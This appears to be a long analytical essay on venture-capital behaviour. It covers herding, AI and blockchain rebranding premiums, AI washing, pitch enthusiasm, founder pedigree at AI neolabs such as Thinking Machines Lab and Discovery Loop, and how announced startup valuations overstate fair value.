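*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* offers a way to test whether reputation changes behaviour. It compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. Its model predicts that the winners will herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. A similar study could follow venture partners after their first big success. If they start to back unfashionable companies, concern for their reputation was probably holding them back before. If they don't, financing risk is a more likely explanation for herding, since even a celebrated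 seed investor needs someone to fund the next round.

Gompers and Lerner used the flow of money into buyout funds to study prices, and the same method could be used to study why startups resemble each other. If startups become more alike after institutions put more money into private investments of all kinds, for reasons unrelated to startups, the supply of money is at least part of the cause. If they become more alike only after a technical advance, investors are more likely responding to an opportunity.

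Investors who care about their reputation may keep weak companies going to avoid admitting a mistake. In the model of *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, they wait for a shock that hits the whole industry, then close their failures along with everyone else's. Even a tiny shock can set off a wave of closures, because so many failing companies have built up. Investors who were only learning whether an idea works would close each company when its own results disappointed, so the failures would be more spread out. But a funding drought also closes many companies at once, including good ones. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the companies were doing just before they closed.

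According to Janeway and colleagues, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 58 technologies over 150 years, some with speculative bubbles and some without. They found that a bubble required uncertainty about a technology's commercial value, members of the public buying shares, and a story that aligned investors' beliefs. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a bubble can form without the last two.

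## Does marketing bring in the money?

A company's name is its shortest pitch to investors. A new name does not change what the company sells, and its announcement has a date, so researchers can see how investors reacted when little else had changed.

### Adding ".com", and removing it

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, examined 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have earned. If a share rises 9% on a day when the market's movement would explain 2%, its abnormal return that day is 7%. Over the ten days around the announcement, the renamed companies' abnormal returns added up to about 74%.

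Companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much after changing their names as those with a lot of it. Prices did not fall back afterwards, and Cooper and colleagues called the increase permanent. That may be too strong, because all the name changes took place before the crash of 2000. According to Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, almost all the companies traded over the counter instead of on a major exchange. A little buying can move the price of such shares a lot.

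After the crash, companies hurried to drop ".com" from their names, and investors rewarded that too. *Name Changes*, Rau's summary of this research, reports abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. This result is harder to interpret than the first, because sixty days leave more time for other news, and a company that drops the name may also be closing a loss-making website, which would be a good reason to buy its shares.

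A company gets cash from a higher share price only if it sells new shares. The best evidence on whether marketing brings in money comes from mutual funds. Rau and two co-authors studied funds that renamed themselves after an investment style that was doing well, or dropped the name of one that was doing badly. Investors had been withdrawing money from these funds in the year before the change. In the year after, the funds took in more money than expected, by about 30% of their assets, or $30 million for a $100 million fund, although their performance was no better than before.

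### Iced tea and the blockchain

In December 2017, the soft-drinks company Long Island Iced Tea changed its name to Long Blockchain, and its share price rose almost 300%. Its blockchain business never started operating. Nasdaq delisted the company the following year, and in 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission revoked the registration of its shares.

In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues looked for the same effect in 8-Ks, the forms that American listed companies file to report important events. They found 82 companies with usable data that had mentioned blockchain or cryptocurrency in an 8-K by June 2018. They called a company speculative if its first such filing showed no track record or serious commitment, for instance if it announced a vague plan along with a change of directors. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding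 the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), 77% of the companies were speculative by this definition.

The speculative companies' shares jumped in the week around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days. Shares of companies with a real blockchain business hardly moved, perhaps because investors already knew about it. The jump was bigger when the price of bitcoin had been rising.

Broader studies find similar but smaller effects. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and finds an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day, with higher returns for speculative announcements. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2019) finds that shares of companies that invested in blockchain rose by almost 13% at first and fell back over the next three months, though the pattern differed sharply depending on how credible the investment was.

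Timing may partly explain why the dot-com gains lasted and the blockchain gains didn't. Internet shares kept rising sharply until March 2000, so a company that joined them in 1998 had more than a year of rising prices ahead, whereas the blockchain filings surged in the same quarter that bitcoin peaked.

### From shoes to AI

In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced that it would become an AI computing business called NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had never sold an AI product and had no experience running data centres. Allbirds' shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Analysts at William Blair, quoted in Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026), attributed the rise to a shortage of tradable shares, automated buying and "unchecked hype".

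The shares fell to $10.91 a day later. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired a former Amazon Web Services executive to run it. *Allbirds jumps after rebranding to Smartbird, new AI-focused CEO* reports that the shares rose 37% on the news, to $5.37, about half their price the day after the April jump. But the company also doubled its convertible financing agreement (borrowing that can turn into shares) from $50 million to $100 million, more than four times what the whole company had been worth before it turned to AI.

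Allbirds is an extreme case. Lamont, who works for an asset manager that may hold shares in these companies, found 33 AI-themed name changes on major American exchanges between 2023 and April 2026, 17 of them in 2025. As far as he knows, most caused no spectacular jump in share price. Another exception was Myseum, whose shares rose 129% after it added ".AI" to its name. Its annual revenue was $550 (not in thousands or millions).

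In *AI Rebrands*, Farran (2026) counts 28 companies that renamed themselves or moved into AI. At their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, an increase of 106%. They have since lost more than half of that gain, and seven of them are worth less than before the change. I would not make much of the 106%, because adding up each company's peak value will produce a large gain for almost any group of volatile shares, whether or not the companies had rebranded.

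Companies can also change what they say without changing their names. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared AI "talk" with AI "walk" at 721 American listed companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024. Li measured talk from managers' prepared remarks on quarterly investor calls, counting only claims about current, in-house AI work so that a company that said it was buying AI from a supplier would not appear to be exaggerating. Walk was the share of jobs on employees' online résumés with AI terms in their descriptions.

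Talk about AI did not predict AI hiring, even two years later. Talk was associated with higher abnormal returns in the days around the call, while having AI staff was not. Over the next 180 trading days, investors marked down companies that had talked without hiring, and only companies with AI staff did better in the long run. A weakness of the staffing data is that it relies on résumés, which employees write themselves, and they have the same reasons as their employers to mention AI. Still, the résumés must contain some real information, because Li found that AI staff predicted AI patents and talk did not.

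Chinese companies do this too. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) covers about 2,300 Chinese listed companies and finds heavy AI talk with little AI investment in 12% of its quarterly observations. *Speculation in the Age of AI* finds that the overvaluation of companies whose talk exceeded their efforts lasted about three quarters.

### What venture investors respond to

All these studies concern listed shares, which strangers can buy in seconds and sell the next day. Venture investors meet the founders and can ask to see the product. They also can't sell for years, so a price jump that fades within a month is no use to them. But early investors depend on later ones, so a label that impresses later investors may be worth paying for even if the early ones don't believe it.

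Founders believe the AI label helps. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI startups. Many called "AI" a buzzword, resented competitors who used it without doing serious technical work, and admitted using it the same way themselves. Yet few could name a concrete benefit they had gained from it. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when the label was less common and possibly more useful.

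The pressure extended beyond the label to accuracy figures and press coverage. One founder said that outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90% and did not ask what the number measured. If a model's top three guesses included the right answer too rarely, the company could count its top five instead to reach 90%. Another founder had trained a model on deliberately varied data so that it would work for more people, but it looked worse than the models of rivals who had tested theirs on easy cases. A third recalled venture investors at an earlier startup who wanted press coverage in order to raise the next round at a higher valuation and "look good to their LPs" (limited partners).

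These are founders' impressions. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, measured what investors did. They collected 1,139 videos that startups had made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. A typical video lasted a little over a minute. Accelerators give very young companies a small investment and some training. Each one offers a fixed sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, so it only decides whether to invest.

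Hu and Ma used software to score founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, then combined the scores into a single measure of how positive each pitch was. An excited, upbeat voice accounted for most of this measure, and smiling for surprisingly little. A pitch one standard deviation more positive than average (more positive than about five-sixths of the others) was three percentage points more likely to be funded. Since only 8.5% of applicants got funded, that is an increase of about 35%. The effect hardly changed when Hu and Ma allowed for the founders' education and experience.

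| | Chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Most positive fifth of pitches | 12.3% |
| All pitches | 8.5% |
| Least positive fifth | 6.1% |

The most enthusiastic applicants had twice the odds of funding that the least enthusiastic had, but seven in eight of the most enthusiastic still received no funding. Warm, friendly words also helped, while founders who talked more about their own ability did worse. The penalty for a flat delivery was about nine times as large for all-women teams as for men.

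The accelerators did not choose better companies by favoring positive pitches. Among the startups they funded, those with more positive pitches later had fewer employees and were less likely to raise another round or survive. This doesn't mean that enthusiasm is bad for a business, because the accelerators may have held enthusiastic founders to a lower standard. Hu and Ma think something like this happened. If an accelerator accepts lively founders whose companies deserve 60 points out of 100, but accepts dull ones only at 75, the dull founders it funds will do better on average, even if delivery has nothing to do with ability.

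Hu and Ma also showed some of the videos to 102 management students at Yale who had taken a course in startup finance. The students earned course credit based on how well the companies they picked had done. They too preferred the positive pitches, mostly because they expected those companies to be more successful. For each standard deviation of positivity, they raised their estimate of a company's chance of survival by two percentage points, while the actual chance was about 12 points lower. Hu and Ma estimate that mistaken beliefs accounted for 82% of the bias, and liking the pitch for the rest.

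The study could not properly test for rare huge successes, which matter most to a venture fund, because too few of the companies had listed or been sold. A rougher check on the top tenth by funding or employment found either no clear relationship or a negative one. A few of the liveliest founders may still have built companies large enough to pay for all the others. The study also concerns how founders speak, not whether they say "AI". Testing the label would mean showing investors the same pitch with and without it.

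### When the claims are false

In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London venture firm, reviewed 2,830 European startups labeled as AI companies. In about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. In many cases an outside database had applied the label, though news reports tended to treat the finding as proof that founders were lying. MMC also reported that AI startups raised 15% to 50% more per round than other technology companies, but this might be due to the quality of the companies as much as to the label. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because using AI no longer distinguishes a startup much when any startup can add a real AI feature in an afternoon by connecting its product to someone else's model.

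Nate made a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any website with one tap. The company raised more than $40 million, and its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did the work. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, and the SEC sued him. According to the indictment, the true rate of automation was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. The company had run out of money and sold its assets in early 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing.

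If the charges are accurate, trying the app would not have exposed the problem, because the orders did go through. Investors were paying a software company's price because software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, whereas a call centre has to hire more staff as orders grow. To find out how the orders were processed, investors would have needed the internal automation figures, and prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to those.

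Builder.ai, a London company, promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. It collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Shortly before, it had cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about a quarter of that.

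A story then spread online that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot. Former employees disputed this in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. They said that the company had openly used human developers to build customers' apps, and that a separate team had been working on real AI tools. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company exaggerated how much of the work AI did, so the marketing was questionable even if the chatbot story is wrong. That report didn't stop investors, who put in most of their money later. But the overstated revenue is better documented than the exaggerated AI claims, and it could have cost investors their money even if the company had never mentioned AI.

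### Is attention a business skill?

Even truthful marketing can worry an investor. Some startups raised money in 2025 largely because so many people were talking about them. The best-known is Cluely, whose AI assistant appears on a user's screen during a call and suggests what to say, without the other people seeing it. Its co-founder Roy Lee had left Columbia University after a dispute over an earlier tool for cheating in programmers' job interviews. Cluely's slogan was "cheat on everything", and in its launch video Lee used the product to lie to his date.

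The company raised $5.3 million in April 2025 and another $15 million in June, in a round led by a16z. Bryan Kim, the a16z partner behind the investment, has argued that momentum is the best protection for a consumer AI company. Models improve so quickly that a technical lead may last only a few months, so a company should win users fast and keep releasing new things. Kim's firm had a stake to defend, but the argument is reasonable. If twenty assistants run on much the same models, customers will probably try the one they have heard of. A founder who can get ten million people to watch a video for almost nothing has an advantage over one who must buy ads, as Pets.com did.

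Cluely's product was easy to copy. In early July, another startup released Glass, a free, open-source program that did much the same thing. Cluely later played down the cheating and sold itself as an assistant for taking notes in meetings, already a crowded category. Notoriety helps less there, because an employer may not want to record its meetings with software from a company famous for deceiving people on calls. Cluely's sales are known mainly from Lee's own statements, so outsiders can't easily tell how many viewers became paying customers.

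Before a round, an investor can ask how many customers who arrived because of a video are still paying six months later, and whether the next thousand customers cost as little to win as the first thousand. These figures are a better test than views or downloads. Good figures would justify paying for attention even if the product were ordinary. Without them, the investor knows only that the founder is good at getting people to look, and the accelerators' experience suggests that investors are rather easy to persuade.

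## How much does the team's pedigree count, and should it?

Pedigree is harder to fake than enthusiasm because a founder's past employers, degrees, publications and earlier companies are mostly on the public record, and an investor can check them in an afternoon. Investors clearly respond to these credentials, but the evidence on whether they predict success is thinner and more mixed.

### What investors say and what they click on

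Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016). The team was an important factor for 95% of the firms, ahead of the business model (83%), the product (74%) and the market (68%). When asked for the single most important factor, 47% of firms chose the team and 37% chose something about the business. Looking back at their results, 96% credited the team for their successes and 92% blamed it for their failures.

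Early-stage investors often have little to go on besides the team's history, because a company with no sales has only a plan and its people. Of the early-stage investors in the survey, 31% made no cash-flow forecast before investing, and 17% used no quantitative measure at all.

Pedigree also helps founders get investors' attention. The average venture firm considered 200 companies a year and invested in four. More than 30% of investments came through the firm's professional network and another 20% from other investors, while only 10% came from founders who had approached the firm themselves. A former Google engineer probably has contacts in those networks that a self-taught programmer in a small town lacks.

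People can be wrong about their own reasons, so an experiment is better evidence than a survey. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws describe one they ran in 2013 on AngelList, a website that connects startups with investors, where Laws worked. They sent about 17,000 emails about 21 startups to some 4,500 investors. An email could include up to three facts if they were impressive enough: where the founders had worked or studied, how much progress the startup had made with customers, and who had already invested. They hid some of these facts at random, so one investor might learn that a founder came from Stanford while another received the same email without that line.

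Investors who opened an email clicked through to the startup's page about 16.5% of the time. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or 13%. Information about the startup's progress or existing investors made no significant difference on average.

The most experienced investors responded only to information about the team, while the least experienced responded to all three kinds of information. Bernstein and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing by team is sensible, since experienced investors have had more chance to learn what works. That is plausible, but results in venture investing take so long to arrive that even an experienced investor has learned from rather few of them. The experiment also measured clicks on a link, which are free, so it shows what makes investors look at a company but not what makes them invest in it.

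### The jockey and the horse

Venture investors like to ask whether to bet on the jockey (the managers) or the horse (the business). Arthur Rock, an early investor in Apple, preferred the jockey and thought that a great team could find a good opportunity even if it had to move into a different market. Don Valentine of Sequoia preferred the horse. Many other firms had turned down the network-equipment maker Cisco for having a weak team, but Valentine invested because he saw a huge market.

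Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to a stock-market listing, and then to an annual report about three years later. At the time of the plan, the median company was 23 months old and had no revenue. Only one of the 50 went on to change its main line of business. The managers changed far more:

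| Still in place from the business plan | At the listing | At the later annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 72% | 44% |
| Next four top executives | about 50% | about 25% |

A check on companies that listed in 2004 gave similar results, with 7.5% changing their line of business. Rock's leap into a new market seems to be rare among companies that go public. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that investors choosing between the business and the team should put somewhat more weight on the business, because a weak manager is easier to replace than a weak idea.

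All 50 companies succeeded at least to the point of listing, so the sample can't show how much founders affect the odds of getting there. Suppose strong founders take 20% of their startups to the stock market and weak ones take 5%. Every company that lists could still replace its chief executive on the way, and a study of only those companies would miss the fourfold difference between founders. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that investors can more often repair management, not that it is unimportant.

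Their advice is also hard to apply to copycat startups. Nine internet pet-food suppliers were all in the same business, so an investor who had decided to back one of them had to choose on some other basis, and the team was an obvious one. Studying the business would mainly have helped by showing that none of the nine was worth backing.

Companies that already owned more assets separable from their people, such as patents and equipment, later replaced more of those people, a result that also matters for AI labs. They could keep their value after a departure because much of it no longer depended on what their people knew.

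### Founders who have done it before

The best evidence in favour of pedigree concerns founders with an earlier success. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein studied founders of venture-backed companies and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 20% for founders who had previously failed and 18% for first-time founders.

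An earlier success matters a good deal, though 70% of these previously successful founders did not repeat it. Experience without success seems to matter very little.

Easier access to money could explain the whole gap, even if the founders were equally able. Suppose every founder has a 40% chance of listing a fully funded company, and companies without full funding never list. If investors fully fund 75% of founders with a past success and 45% of the others, then 30% of the first group and 18% of the second will succeed, which is the same gap as in the study. Good engineers and large customers also prefer to commit to a founder with a record, and both make success more likely.

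Part of the advantage seems to be timing. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had once picked a good year for their industry tended to do so again. Gompers and his co-authors think this is partly skill, and that suppliers and customers add to the advantage by backing people they expect to succeed.

A fund can profit from backing a previously successful founder whether that founder is more skilled or just attracts more money, but only if the price is reasonable. Other investors can also see the earlier success, so they bid up the valuation, and a 30% chance of success at twice the price is a worse deal than an 18% chance. The reason these founders do better matters more for the economy as a whole. If they do better only because investors give them money that unknown founders would have used equally well,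 their success isn't evidence that the money went to the right people.

### Credentials in the earlier booms

Data on founders in the dot-com boom are scarce. Of the 50 companies that Kaplan and colleagues studied, 31 listed between 1998 and 2000, so their results largely describe that period, though more of the companies were in biotechnology than in software. They also cite a 2005 study by Christine Beckman and Diane Burton of young high-tech companies in Silicon Valley, which found that the founding team's background predicted neither venture funding nor a listing. This seems to conflict with what investors say about themselves. One possible reason is that nearly all founders in Silicon Valley already had similar backgrounds, so background couldn't distinguish the companies that succeeded from those that failed.

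Business experience does not always predict how a startup will do. Google succeeded although its founders were students with no business record. Julie Wainwright had already run Reel.com, an online film retailer, before she led Pets.com, but her experience could not reduce the cost of shipping dog food, and the company failed.

The evidence for crypto is anecdotal. Prosecutors said that Centra's website listed executives who did not exist. If so, the people behind the company evidently believed that credentials sold tokens. Sam Bankman-Fried had real credentials, a physics degree from MIT and experience at Jane Street, a trading firm known for hiring clever people. These were decent evidence that he could build an exchange, and FTX did become a large one, but they did not show whether he would misuse customers' money.

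### Three laboratories

Investors in neolabs are betting almost entirely on the team, because many of these labs have little else to sell for their first year or two. There are at least several dozen neolabs, and three of the best known show how much investors will pay.

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Safe Superintelligence | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known founder | Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI | Jeff Dean, former chief scientist of Google |
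| First large round | about $2 billion, July 2025 | $1 billion, 2024 | $1.2 billion, announced December 2026 |
| Valuation | $12 billion in 2025; seeking $40 billion in late 2026 | $32 billion in 2025 | not disclosed |
| Products | a service for customising models; its own Inkling models | none by January 2026 | none yet |
| Departed co-founders | four of six | Daniel Gross | none announced |

Thinking Machines' investors paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company. That is roughly the share a seed investor would expect at any startup, but the price was several hundred times what investors pay in a typical American seed round.

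Safe Superintelligence has told the public almost nothing. Sutskever once said it might not release a product until it had a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful models safer and easier to control. In January 2026, when it had not yet released a model, Kahn and Goldman (2026) wrote in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that it might be struggling to settle on a business model. Investors gave it another $5 billion in the third quarter anyway. They may have seen results in private, but if they haven't, they are still paying for Sutskever's reputation more than two years after the company began.

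Discovery Loop is the newest of the three. Dean joined Google in 1999 and co-founded its Google Brain research team, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). He left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, also long-serving Google researchers. They want to automate research with AI agents that propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again. The agents are starting with the company's own machine learning work, and the founders hope to move on to developing medicines and cheaper solar energy.

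In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that the company has 43 people, so it has raised about $28 million per person. Its agents have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", and it has begun sharing early results with a few companies. We can't tell much from the number of loops without knowing how much improvement they produced. Dean also writes that the staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name.

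Discovery Loop's valuation is also secret, though Business Insider reported talks in August at around $10 billion, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), from an investor news site, called the company's commercial plans undefined and said the round was priced on pedigree.

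More than 200 individuals joined the round, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Many of them can judge Dean's work far better than an ordinary venture partner can. But they are also close to each other, so their endorsements amount to far fewer than 200 independent opinions. LeCun runs his own neolab, AMI Labs, which raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March, and Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund. Alphabet, another investor, is the parent company of the founders' old employer. Partners at Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, wrote a report arguing that neolabs are not copies of one another.

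### What happened at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines has the longest public record of the three, and much of it concerns people leaving. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, another original researcher. By April, nine members of the founding team had left, five of them for Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

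Lilian Weng, a fourth co-founder, left in July. She told colleagues that the stress and workload of a startup had become too much for her health. Within days she was back at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She had written that she hoped not to be a co-founder in her next job. Her case shows a limit to what investors can learn from pedigree, because an outstanding research career is not evidence that someone will want to help run a company.

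According to Kahn and Goldman, neolabs lose staff partly because the big companies can offer more cash, shares that are easier to sell, and more chips for running larger experiments. At Thinking Machines, an unclear product direction had also frustrated some employees, but a former OpenAI researcher who knew people there thought the departures were mostly about money.

Once Weng left, Thinking Machines had lost 13 of its 42 founding members, according to a Chinese article that Huxiu republished. It had kept 69% of them, so The Next Web overstated the losses when it wrote in April that the company had lost most of the team it was built around. That rate isn't unusual, since The Next Web also reports that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%, though the periods may differ. Losing four of six co-founders is more serious, because their names had helped to justify the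 $12 billion valuation.

Even so, the company began releasing products. In October 2025 it had launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other companies' open models (training a finished model further to suit a particular task). In July 2026 it released Inkling, a large model trained from scratch that anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the announcement, says the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". In a test where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, it scored level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind six others. That is respectable for a first model from a young company that had just lost nine members of its founding team. A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated news brief.

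Investors do not seem to have lost interest either. In *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, Dina (2026) reported that the company was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. The news came from a16z, which led the seed round and was briefing its limited partners. By November the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at $40 billion, according to Statsenko (2026) on the Russian business site RB.ru.

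That would be more than three times the 2025 valuation, for a company that had lost a third of its original people. This might mean investors had put too much weight on individual names, and that what remained, including Murati, chief scientist John Schulman and a working model, was worth more than the people who left. But AI valuations in general rose steeply over the same period, and the company had already been discussing a $50 billion valuation a year earlier, before most of the departures. An outsider can't tell how much higher the price would have been if everyone had stayed.

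### The case for paying for researchers

Very few people have led the training of a leading AI model. Much of what they know is not in published papers, such as which promising methods fail in larger models, and a team without this knowledge can waste months of expensive computing finding out. Tulloch's package at Meta was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years. Even if that figure is exaggerated, large companies with good information about researchers' abilities have been willing to pay very large sums to employ them.

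Well-known founders also attract other good people. Dean says Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch, and he and his colleagues held more than 400 interviews before they had an office. After Thinking Machines lost its first chief technology officer, it gave the job to Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build models. An unknown founder with the same plan would have had to search for such people and probably pay them more.

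A strong team can also limit investors' losses if the research fails, because a larger company might buy the startup for its staff. Pets.com, by contrast, had little worth buying when it shut down.

A strong team protects investors less than it seems to, because the researchers can leave. Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for all of Thinking Machines, and after its founder, Mira Murati, refused, Meta hired founding members one at a time. Investors share the proceeds when a buyer acquires the whole company, but they get nothing when it hires the researchers directly.

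Investors try to keep founders and staff from leaving through vesting, which makes them earn their shares over several years and give up the rest if they leave early. Gompers and colleagues found that venture firms are reluctant to negotiate over this term. But a researcher with 1% of a $12 billion company, vesting over four years, would earn $30 million a year on paper by staying, if the valuation holds and a buyer eventually appears. Andrew Tulloch's reported package at Meta comes to $250 million a year. Even that did not keep him there for long. He was leaving by September 2026, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

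A startup can protect itself against departures by turning what its researchers know into something the company owns. Kaplan and colleagues found such assets in companies that could survive a change of staff. A trained model, a large set of customers or well-built internal software stays with the company when the researchers leave. By this measure, Thinking Machines is a safer investment now than it was with all six co-founders and no product. Discovery Loop has started doing this by building its own tools for running experiments, but for now most of its value still depends on people who could leave.

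### When every rival has a famous founder

A good credential is less useful to an investor when most of a founder's competitors have it too. In August 2026, the month Dean's company began, Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer of OpenAI, was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for another AI-for-science startup (Sunil, 2026, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation of at least $750*). Veterans of OpenAI, Google and Meta also run many of the other neolabs.

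For example, suppose 100 labs are competing for one prize, and a famous founder triples a lab's chance of winning it.

| Labs with a famous founder | Chance of winning for each of them | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 of 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 90 of 100 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Pedigree triples a lab's chance of winning in both the first row and the last. But a lab with a famous founder is less than half as likely to win in the last row as in the first, when such labs were rare. An investor who keeps paying the first-row price for pedigree in the last row will pay more than twice what the lab is worth. Having several prizes would raise all the percentages without changing this comparison.

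When nearly every contender has a strong pedigree, finer differences matter more. One is whether a founder's record matches the job. Leading the training of large models shows that someone can do that work, but it is much weaker evidence that they can sell drugs or solar panels. Another is how much the founder's earlier employer contributed to that record. Dean and Ghemawat did much of their best-known work with Google's computers, data and colleagues, and $1.2 billion can buy only some of that.

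Investors sometimes fund labs without a famous founder. Young researchers who had never run a big company's AI work started Flapping Airplanes in late 2025 to look for ways to train AI with less data and computing. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Its founders had good academic credentials, so investors were hardly ignoring pedigree. But their credentials were not obviously better than those of hundreds of other young researchers, so the idea, or the shortage of famous founders still looking for money, must also have mattered.

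## What do the announced round sizes and valuations mean?

Flapping Airplanes reached a $6 billion valuation in October 2026, when investors put in $1 billion for part of the company. The valuation is the price they paid per new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Analysts value listed companies the same way, which works because a listed company's shares are usually identical. But a startup usually creates a new class of preferred shares each time it raises money, and the newest class often carries rights that the older ones lack.

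### What Square was worth

In October 2014 the payments company Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. Newspapers reported a valuation of $6 billion, which is $15.46 multiplied by Square's 388 million shares, counting employees' options. But the new investors had also received two promises. If another company bought Square, they would get at least $15.46 a share before any other shareholder was paid. If Square went public, they would get stock worth at least $18.56 for each share. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, built a model to price such promises and estimated that Square was worth $2.2 billion.

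Square listed thirteen months later at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing. The investors from the 2014 round received about $93 million of extra shares, enough to bring the value of their holding to $18.56 for each share they had bought. This gave them a 20% gain on paper, even though the listing price was 42% below what they had paid, and diluted the other shareholders.

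Gornall and Strebulaev did the same calculation for 135 American companies that had raised money at valuations above $1 billion, using the charters in which companies set out the rights of each class of share. The announced valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and the gap ranged from 5% to 187%. At the average, a company announced at $1 billion was worth about $680 million, and 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion. Common shares, the kind that founders and employees hold, were overvalued by 56%. Three rights of the newest investors did much of the damage:

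| Right | What it does | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority over all other investors | The newest investors get their money back first if the company is sold | 30% |
| Veto over a low-priced IPO | They can refuse to give up their preferred shares if the listing price is too low | 24% |
| Guaranteed return in an IPO | They receive extra shares if the listing price is too low | 15% |

"Fair value" here is an estimate that assumes the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares. The model uses that price to calculate what shares with weaker rights are worth. If those investors overpaid, the company is worth even less than this estimate.

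A headline valuation can also rise while the company's value falls. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money by promising the new investors twice their money back ahead of other shareholders. Its announced valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%.

The companies in this study had all raised their latest rounds by early 2017, so it would be a mistake to use it to cut every AI valuation by a third. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026), which uses Carta's data, finds that some investor-friendly terms, such as a right to more than the original investment in a sale, remain rare. But these terms were also uncommon in the older sample, so their rarity doesn't show that the gap has closed. According to Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026), in a 2026 ranking of venture firms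 Strebulaev still uses an average overstatement of nearly 50% for companies valued at over $1 billion.

The size of the gap should depend on how a company is likely to end up. The right to be paid first is worth most if the company sells for less than its headline valuation but more than nothing. The gap should therefore be small for a neolab that will end up either enormous or worthless, and larger for one that a bigger company may buy cheaply for its staff.

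### One seed round, two prices

David Silver, a well-known former Google DeepMind scientist, pitched Ineffable Intelligence to one venture firm in a half-hour Zoom call, without slides or a memo. The firm was not convinced, but other investors were. The company, which has no product or revenue, announced a $1.1 billion seed round, reportedly the largest in Europe, at a $5.1 billion valuation.

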